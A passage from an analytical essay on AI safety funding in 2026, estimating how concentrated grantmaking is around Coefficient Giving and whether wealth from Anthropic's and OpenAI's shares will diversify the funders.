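| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
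| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its estimate for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Ten months of grants, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10m | A €50m pledge over three to seven years |
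| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months of grants, scaled up |
| LTFF and its successor | $1.2m | $4m | Mostly the LTFF's last balance |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share, so it is 1 for a lone funder and 0.1 for ten equal funders. It falls from 0.54 in 2025, close to the score for two equal funders, to 0.33 in 2026, about the score for three.

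Coefficient Giving's total more than doubles, but its share falls because the other funders' combined total rises more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Astralis and Macroscopic account for about 80% of that rise. Their 2026 figures are all targets, upper limits or estimates.

The LTFF had shrunk below the $3 million a year estimated in mid-2026. Its grants database and payout chart both show 20 grants worth $1.16 million in 2025, so the $3.7 million it closed with was enough for about three years of grants at that pace.

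### How firm the shares are

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds the public grants of its AI fund ($324 million) to those of a second fund for catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). The second fund may include some work that has little to do with AI, but the public list of grants is also incomplete. Coefficient Giving has since said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field, which is more than its AI fund's entire public total.

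The gap is much larger in 2026. By mid-October the two funds had listed about $287 million in grants. That total excludes $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and $10 million for a new institute. Together, these three grants total at least $240 million, more than 80% of the listed amount.

The $1 billion is what Coefficient Giving plans to give for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because some of its grantmakers would spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. The effect on its share depends on how much of the $1 billion goes to AI, and the other large entries matter as well:

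| Change to the 2026 figures | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 54% |
| Only $700m of its $1bn goes to AI (an invented figure) | 45% |
| Longview moves $350m, as an August estimate had it | 50% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130m it was finalising in June | 58% |
| The other funders all give half of what Manifund expects | 70% |

In the last case, the share would hardly have fallen since 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest uncertainty among the other funders, since by November it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. Its zero for 2025 also depends on what counts as a safety grant. *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a $50 million fund for community nonprofits that the foundation launched in 2025, but the fund's grants were not for safety.

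Double counting matters much less. Some of BlueDot's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the LTFF sent most of its last balance through Lightcone Commons, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Astralis and Macroscopic are running a joint call for proposals worth about $10 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Even if all of BlueDot's grants and the whole joint call were counted twice, removing the duplicates would cut the total by roughly $27 million and raise Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point.

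The table also leaves out governments and most companies. It omits the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the computing power that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers, valued at $250 million over five years. It also omits AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which makes sense here because independent groups cannot apply for that money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes gifts that Anthropic's co-founders have promised, which are not in the table either.

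### Whether another funder could step in

A funder's share of the field's money is a poor guide to how much any one grantee depends on it. The field would look diverse if five funders each gave 20% of the money, but if no two of them supported the same group, every grantee would depend on a single funder. Most grantees could survive the departure of a funder that gave 54% of the money if it never provided more than a quarter of any group's budget.

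Redwood Research's funding from Coefficient Giving would be hard to replace. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. This is probably one year of the two-year grant above. Replacing it would take more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund is giving to 114 organisations this year, or 90% of what Manifund expects from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Macroscopic's grants go up to $15 million, and Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money, but Redwood has investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and might not want to depend on the foundation. That leaves Longview, which would have to persuade its donors to put almost a fifth of the year's expected giving into one group.

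Someone who needs $50,000 has more options. BlueDot had made 95 career-transition grants by November, averaging about $59,000. About 40 people can approve quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund, the GTR fund, Lightcone Commons and the LTFF's successor also take applications. So a new researcher depends on the dominant funder less than its 54% share suggests, while Redwood depends on it more.

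Most of the other funders' money is also hard to apply for. Of the $852 million, $690 million belongs to five funders that don't accept general applications: the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some of them run occasional calls for proposals, but a group that lost its main grant would mostly have to wait for one of them to take an interest.

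More funders can make a small fund's grant more likely to displace someone else's money. If one other funder has a 30% chance of covering a $50,000 project, a small fund's grant adds $35,000 on average, as in the think-tank example. If four such funders decide independently, the chance that at least one would pay is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and the same grant adds only about $12,000. If all four follow the same adviser and always reach the same decision, the chance is still 30% and the grant still adds $35,000.

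### Separate funders with shared money or advice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to have nearly doubled its giving in a year, with the increase coming from Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. Until 2026 the fund's money came from Jaan Tallinn, and in 2025 it recommended $34.3 million in grants. In 2026 Tallinn is paying for $34.1 million of the main round and Moskovitz for the other $29 million. Adding that $29 million and the roughly $5 million that Moskovitz planned to put into Lightcone Commons to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion raises the share from 54% to 56%.

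The change is small for the field but large for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since Moskovitz now pays for 46% of its main round. The fund still offers some independence from Coefficient Giving, because its own twelve recommenders assess the applications. A grantee supported by both is assessed by two separate groups but could lose funding from both if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety.

BlueDot's arrival as a funder also added less choice than it seems to, because people changing careers now apply to BlueDot instead of Coefficient Giving. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its own career-transition grant programme, gave BlueDot money to take over the work, and began sending applicants there.

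The funders' advisers also overlap. JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, as is Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. This overlap makes the funders more likely to share blind spots, though it also helps them avoid paying twice for the same work and doesn't necessarily make them agree.

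A list of several funders is therefore weak evidence that a grantee is independent of any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research nonprofit raised this money in 2025 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an industry-backed safety fund. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is itself a major Coefficient Giving grantee, and the industry-backed fund now seems to be winding down. To judge how much FAR.AI depends on Coefficient Giving, one would need to know how much each funder gave.

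Funders that make decisions separately can still run short of money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI", so a fall in AI companies' value could hit both. A commenter on a draft thought this might matter less than it seems, since safety funding could be less valuable if AI had stalled.

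### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 and combines money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others. It uses the S-Process, a method that Habryka and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The method addresses the giver's dilemma that GiveWell faced in 2014. Lightcone Commons describes this dilemma on its site as every charitable funder wanting to give last.

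Under the procedure in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them if they were the round's only funder, and says how much each project should get before the money moves on to the next. Funders can rank projects the same way, or rank evaluators and let them choose. Funders share a project's cost in proportion to their budgets, but only up to the amount they all want it to get. A funder that wants the project to get more than the others do pays the extra alone.

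Take the amounts in Habryka's tentative list: $10 million from Tallinn, $5 million from Moskovitz and $2 million from the LTFF. Leave out the other funders, and imagine a project that Tallinn and Moskovitz would each fund up to $170,000 and the LTFF up to $220,000:

| | Tallinn pays | Moskovitz pays | LTFF pays | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $170,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
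| Next $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total with the LTFF | $100,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $220,000 |
| Total without the LTFF | $113,333 | $56,667 | $0 | $170,000 |

The LTFF pays $70,000, but the project gains only $50,000. The other $20,000 goes back to Tallinn and Moskovitz, so the offset rate is 0.29. If the LTFF had wanted the project to have only $170,000, as they did, the rate would have been 1.

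The software moves the freed $20,000 to the next projects in Tallinn's and Moskovitz's rankings. By default, all funders and evaluators can see everyone's rankings, and a funder can simulate the round before committing any money. This shows it roughly how much of its gift the others would offset and where their money would go instead, which donors elsewhere in this field have to guess.

Evaluators do not need to leave out a good project because they expect someone else to fund it, since the software adjusts for that. They can read and argue with one another's written assessments unless the writer restricts access. When one funder changes its budget or ranking, all the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the result. Funders then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars any that miss the deadline from future rounds.

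A funder can still gain by hiding its interest. If Moskovitz left the project out of his ranking, Tallinn and the LTFF would together cover the first $170,000, and Moskovitz would have another $50,000 to spend elsewhere. The others might notice and lower their offers, but they could not easily tell whether he was holding back or disliked the project.

The procedure also allows a deliberate full offset. A funder can give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget for grants that cannot wait. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project is then awarded $30,000 in the next round, $10,000 of the award repays the grantor and the project receives the other $20,000. The project still gets $30,000 in total, but it gets the first $10,000 sooner and would keep that money even if it were turned down in the round.

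Habryka dropped the special treatment that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives to matching pledges, and asked evaluators to treat a match as ordinary evidence about a grant's value. One commenter supported the change, saying it would be strange to count a Coefficient Giving grant as a match for money that Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons, since both would come largely from the same fortune.

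Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on $10 million from other funders. The rest of the tentative list came to about $14.3 million, enough to meet the condition without the LTFF's $2 million. The LTFF's gift therefore probably did not bring in any of Tallinn's money.

Lightcone Commons has decided its first round of grants. It had planned to distribute $15–25 million, but by 1 November it expected to distribute about $45 million. It no longer publishes how much Tallinn and Moskovitz are each giving, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from each. One of the grantees is Manifold Markets, the earlier LTFF success, which reported a joint award of $275,000.

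With $2 million in a $45 million round, the LTFF would pay only about $2,200 towards a $50,000 project that every funder wanted. Nearly all of its money could go to projects it valued more than the others did. But several of the LTFF's managers are also evaluators, and other funders can choose to follow their rankings. The more those funders do so, the more often they will want the same projects as the LTFF and offset its money.

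Coefficient Giving is not among the funders that Lightcone Commons names, so the simulation cannot show how Coefficient Giving will respond. If it also supports one of the winning projects, it can still reduce its next grant to that project.

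## Whether wealth from AI-company shares will end single-funder dominance

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees have promised much of their stock to charity, and the OpenAI Foundation holds a fortune of similar size in OpenAI. A small part of this wealth could pay for several AI safety funders as large as Coefficient Giving. But if the money passes through Coefficient Giving, AI safety funding could become more concentrated.

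### Pledges, donor-advised funds and grants

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press. That implies they together own about 9.3% of the company. When Fortune (2026) described the pledge in January, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion.

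Founders often hold on to shares to keep control, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own gets 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder decisions through a special share with no economic value. They can therefore give away ordinary shares without losing those votes.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching. Under a programme for early hires, Anthropic added three dollars for every dollar of donated stock. In the earlier notation, a three-to-one match makes a dollar worth 4*p* − 3*b*. With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, that is 16 if the match comes from another AI safety funder. But Anthropic's stockholders bear the cost of its matching shares, as *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes.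 If they would have done nothing for the donor's causes, *b* is zero and the dollar is worth 40. This match brings new money into charity, whereas Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF mostly moved money within the field.

Many employees put their gifts in a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and makes grants later on the donor's advice. The donor can't take the money back, but US law sets no deadline for granting it. Political theorist Rob Reich and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger disagreed about how much the lack of a deadline matters in Asterisk's July 2026 discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich thought the accounts let money sit idle for years. Berger's impression was that they paid out around 20% a year on average, far more than a typical foundation. Reich answered that some accounts pay out almost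 nothing, which can't be seen from an average.

Anthropic has also proposed a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, or $75 billion at the listing price. Stockholders must first approve it, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company would own the fund outright, and the only use the proposal describes in detail is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic plans to keep funding its safety research internally, so the fund may do little for independent safety groups.

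The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It granted about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of the stake. In October 2026 it announced another $50 million, for 163 community nonprofits rather than AI safety. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, however, it said the foundation would initially put $25 billion into health and "AI resilience", which includes safety work. Reich said the foundation had also pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Berger suspected it would eventually become a private foundation, which by law must pay out about 5% of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion on a $167 billion stake.

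Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. It may be Good Ventures, though the couple have not confirmed this. If it is, the dominant funder's wealth has grown with Anthropic's value.

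| Source | Pledged or held | Granted so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112bn pledged | No public total |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching shares | Perhaps $60bn or more, partly in donor-advised funds | No public total |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75bn proposed | None announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn held at the end of 2025 | $41m in 2025, and at least $50m announced in 2026 |
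| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Billions, in an unnamed nonprofit | Not disclosed |

### The $37 billion estimate

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, has written of an AI windfall of $37 billion or more a year. The figure matches an estimate by Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of wealth in May and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year. More recent information changes each pool but hardly changes the total:

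| | Ransohoff's estimate | With figures published since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $167bn |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching shares | $60bn | $113bn |
| Total | $370bn | $392bn |
| 10% a year | $37bn | $39bn |

The $113 billion is a very approximate inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that earlier pledges and the proposed fund together come to roughly 20% of its shares. Subtracting 5% for the fund and about 7.5% for the founders leaves about 7.5% for everyone else. The "roughly 20%" could easily be off by a percentage point, which would change the result by $15 billion.

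The spending rate affects the estimate more than the size of any one pool. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. At 5%, the updated total yields about $20 billion a year. Reich pointed out that rich people gave away only about 1–1.5% a year even after earlier waves of wealth, and 1.5% would yield $6 billion. Ransohoff also gave a high case of around $100 billion, in which both companies double in value and donors who worry about AI spend 15%. Berger thought the central estimate was reasonable as an order of magnitude but that the range was much wider than a single number suggests.

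All these figures cover every cause the donors might support, including medicine and global health. They also describe what donors may intend to spend, which depends on finding enough projects they like. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much will go to AI safety.

### One large channel or several funders

Suppose 5% of the $37 billion, or roughly $2 billion a year, goes to AI safety, and the existing funders keep the budgets that Manifund expects for 2026. The new donors might give all their money through Coefficient Giving, or set up four funders that each give $500 million and decide separately.

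To compare offset rates, suppose a small project needs $50,000 and only Coefficient Giving and the new funders might pay for it. The probabilities here are invented. In 2026, Coefficient Giving has a 30% chance of funding the project. If Coefficient Giving's budget triples, it can lower its bar for grants, and the chance rises to 50%. If there are four new funders instead, each of the five funders has a 30% chance. The value of the large funders' next dollar starts at 8 and halves when the field's money roughly doubles, as it would with logarithmic returns.

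| | 2026 | All through Coefficient Giving | Four new funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI safety giving | $1.85bn | $3.85bn | $3.85bn |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 54% | 78% | 26% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Chance that a large funder would pay for the project | 30% | 50% | 83% |
| Average amount a small fund's $50,000 adds | $35,000 | $25,000 | $8,400 |
| Value of the large funders' next dollar | 8 | 4 | 4 |
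| Value of a small fund's dollar, if the project is worth 10 | 9.4 | 7 | 5 |

A small fund's grant to an ordinary good project therefore loses value in both cases, and loses the most when the new funders are separate. Having more funders makes each one easier to replace, but it also makes grantees less dependent on any one of them, since the researcher now has an 83% chance of getting the money from someone else.

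The lower bar assumes that the large funders spend everything they receive. If Coefficient Giving could only double its AI safety giving, it would have to delay spending $1 billion of the new money, and the value of the next dollar would fall to about 5 instead of 4. Separate funders could have the same problem, since each would have to hire staff and find grantees.

Berger expected something between the two cases. He thought new donors would defer to organisations like his to some degree, but "well under 50 percent", and that the OpenAI Foundation wouldn't defer at all. If 30% of the new money went through Coefficient Giving and the four new funders divided the rest equally, Coefficient Giving's share would be 42% and the Herfindahl index 0.21. It would still be the largest funder by far, but no longer supply most of the money. Berger has a reason to understate his organisation's dominance,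 and Asterisk gets money from Coefficient Giving. But he also has a reason to overstate its influence when seeking donors, and he didn't do that here.

### Lewars's case for a second large funder

Lewars argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He compared the present situation to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. One programme officer, judging under uncertainty, can more or less decide whether a grantee survives. Lewars had sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A second funder of the same size would give them another place to seek funding.

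A second funder would also catch some mistakes. If Coefficient Giving wrongly rejects 20% of good projects and a second funder does the same for unrelated reasons, both will reject only 4%. Lewars thought people in separate organisations were more likely to disagree usefully than the same people on one team. He also worried that a dominant funder's opinions determine which causes and groups other funders look at, so a project it overlooks may never be properly evaluated by anyone.

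His other concern about size was that no single organisation is good at every kind of grant. Assessing a $100 million proposal takes different procedures from assessing a $100,000 one, and a new group can run out of money during a slow review. That is a good argument for specialised funders, though they need not be independent. Coefficient Giving has handed its career-transition grants to BlueDot. This solves the problem of size, but the same funder still controls much of the money.

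Lewars doubted that a large grantmaker could more than double its grants in a year, and this claim about capacity is easier to check. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion, so his limit would hold the two to about $2.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving has since announced plans on this scale, but its payments for GiveWell's recommended grants have lagged well behind them, which supports his view that money can arrive faster than an organisation can spend it well.

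A dominant funder is a single point of failure. Suppose any large funder has a 10% chance of collapsing over some period. With one funder, there is a 10% chance that grantees lose everything. With two funders half the size and independent risks, there is a 1% chance that both collapse and an 18% chance that exactly one does. The expected loss is 10% of the money either way, but total loss is much rarer with two funders. Some grantees could survive a halving of their budgets but none could survive losing everything, so two funders are better for the field.

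Lewars suggested that donors help mid-sized grantmakers grow from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, and that the very richest consider building a new organisation. He did not want Coefficient Giving or GiveWell to shrink. He has an interest in this advice because he runs an advisory firm for large donors and a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year, which he would like to expand to between $50 million and $100 million. He disclosed both and told readers to discount his arguments accordingly. The case for independent funders doesn't depend on his motives, but his optimism about mid-sized funds deserves more caution.

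### The costs he accepts

Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and Lewars expected new funders to hire them away from existing ones. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 and said it competes for staff with AI companies offering millions of dollars a year. If a new AI safety funder recruits ten people from Coefficient Giving, the field gains an independent organisation but not much capacity. In response to this shortage, Lewars pointed to the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who had recently lost their jobs. They could help a global health funder a great deal, but few of them could assess a proposal for research on the inner workings of language models.

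New funders may also make worse decisions for a few years. Suppose Coefficient Giving's grants do 8 units of good per dollar and a newcomer's do 6. If Coefficient Giving could spend the money immediately, giving it to the newcomer would lose a quarter of the value. But if the money would lose half its value while waiting to be spent, Coefficient Giving's later grants would do only 4 units of good per original dollar, and the newcomer would do better. The two would be equal if the money kept 75% of its value. The case for an inexperienced funder is therefore strongest when the experienced one already has more money than it can use.

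Separate funders also duplicate work and sometimes fill the same funding gap twice. They can avoid this by talking to each other, but that takes staff time too, unless a system such as Lightcone Commons does most of the coordination.

Lewars was most concerned that the unilateralist's curse might lead someone to fund a harmful project. In the model used earlier, adding a second funder raises the chance of funding by about 13 percentage points, both for a good project worth 1 and for a harmful one worth −1. Two funders are therefore better than one if the good projects would do more total good than the harmful ones would do harm. Lewars expected fewer than fifteen large funders and thought a group that small would be fairly safe, especially if its members compared notes. The model supports comparing notes, but it doesn't support the claim that a small group is fairly safe without doing so,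 because if fourteen funders decide alone, there is a 91% chance that at least one backs a given harmful project.

### New donors who think alike

New organisations will not provide independent opinions if their donors come from the same company, belong to the same social circle and use the same advisers. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Shultz (2026) criticises the same ties in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, and considers even many of the less committed employees sympathetic to the movement. Flores Vryn argues in *AI Wealth Could Generate $100 Billion in Annual Philanthropy* that the new donors, in their enthusiasm for new institutions and talent, overlook how insular their own circles are.

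If the four new funders in the example always made the same decisions, they would in effect be one funder with $2 billion a year. That funder would replace Coefficient Giving as the dominant one, supplying 52% of the field's money, and the Herfindahl index would be 0.35, slightly higher than in 2026.

Donors whose wealth comes from AI-company shares are unlikely to agree completely. The OpenAI Foundation's leaders have different priorities from Anthropic's employees, and effective altruists disagree about AI policy and which causes come first. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. He expected medium-sized donors to play an outsized role.

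The new donors may still end up giving through the same organisations for practical reasons. In Reich's experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give highly effectively, finish within their lifetimes, and avoid employing a large staff. He thought they could usually have only two of these, unless they gave through an organisation such as Coefficient Giving. A busy engineer with $5 million in a donor-advised fund is unlikely to hire a grantmaker. Reich has long criticised large-scale philanthropy, which makes his recommendation of Coefficient Giving more persuasive, though he was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it.

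So shared advisers may matter more than shared beliefs. Counting how often the new funders support projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down would be a much better test of whether the field has diversified than counting separately named organisations.

### Wealth that moves with AI shares

The calculation in favour of two funders assumed that their risks were independent. If both hold shares in AI companies and would collapse together, the chance of losing everything goes back to 10%. A second funder would still protect grantees if the other had a scandal or lost interest, but not if AI shares crashed.

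The new money is vulnerable because it is concentrated in two AI companies. Stan observed in September that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI, Anthropic donors' pledged wealth is in Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tuna's unnamed nonprofit also holds Anthropic shares. Bad news about AI profits could therefore hit all of them at once. The founders' pledge grew about fivefold in ten months and could shrink as quickly.

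Anthropic's proposed fund would exaggerate these swings, because its board could add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first such rise would take the company to $2.25 trillion and the fund's stake from 5% to 7%. The fund's holdings would more than double, from $75 billion to $157.5 billion.

The risk is smaller for donors who sell their shares. Once a donor-advised fund is free to sell its Anthropic shares, it can buy a broad mix of investments and stop depending on one company. The FTX Future Fund's donors never diversified in this way. Most Anthropic employees can't yet either, because they cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

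Grantees should be careful about expanding before then. Suppose a group hires staff because a donor has promised to give 10% of a $10 million holding each year. If the shares lose half their value, the yearly gift falls from $1 million to $500,000, and the group's other AI-rich donors are probably cutting back too. A small fund with cash could do unusual good in such a year. But it has to raise that cash outside the industry or sell donated shares promptly, because a fund that relies on new gifts from Anthropic's employees will run short at the same time as its grantees.

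### Whether the new donors will support critics

Some AI safety groups investigate the companies whose shares look likely to fund the field, and others campaign for those companies to slow down. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so a grant to such a group could create trouble for directors the foundation chose. Anthropic would own its fund outright and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It has not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund.

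Bass (2026), a hostile commentator from outside the field, went further, calling for a congressional investigation and claiming that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funders gain when Anthropic's shares rise. Bass relies on an unconfirmed account of where Moskovitz and Tuna's stake went, and assumes, without offering direct evidence, that METR's staff would change their findings to protect a funder's investments. Still, a safety group whose funders own Anthropic shares will find it harder to convince sceptics that it is impartial, even if its work is honest.

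Moskovitz's behaviour counts against the simplest version of the charge. On the day Anthropic listed, he said it and its competitors were moving too fast and should "slow down and stop racing". A slowdown might well reduce the value of the stake he and Tuna had given away. But he no longer stands to profit personally from that stake, and he doesn't work at Anthropic.

An employee who still holds $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if the price falls 1%. A single critical report will rarely move the price of a $1.5 trillion company that much, so the money alone is a weak reason to refuse to fund one. Loyalty to colleagues and a belief that Anthropic is making AI safer are probably stronger reasons. People who thought its critics were right would be less likely to have joined.

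This leaves a role for small funds whose money comes from elsewhere. In the example with four new funders, a small fund's $50,000 added only $8,400 to an ordinary project, because at least one of the five large funders would probably have paid. If a group that investigates AI companies had only a 10% chance of getting the money from the five large funders combined, the same grant would add $45,000.

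### What has reached small funds

Little of this wealth has visibly reached small AI safety funds so far. Manifund's giving has grown only modestly this year, and the Transformative AI Fund started with money left over from the LTFF, not with a large gift from Anthropic's founders. The published totals don't identify every donor, so some employees may be giving to these funds, but the amounts must be small next to the sums pledged.

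The larger sums at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons came mostly from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were already major donors. Outside AI safety, Shorb said he had made contact with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

Berger advised donors who already had cash to spend it faster, because the best funding gaps might be gone once the new money arrived. If a small fund supports a good project this winter, it is less likely to displace another funder's grant than if it waits a year. For example, Coefficient Giving might have a 30% chance of covering a $50,000 request now, while five large funders might have a combined 83% chance by 2028. In that case, the small fund's grant would add about four times as much to the project's expected budget now as it would in 2028. The advantage is smaller if the project can wait,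 since one of those funders may pay for it later anyway.
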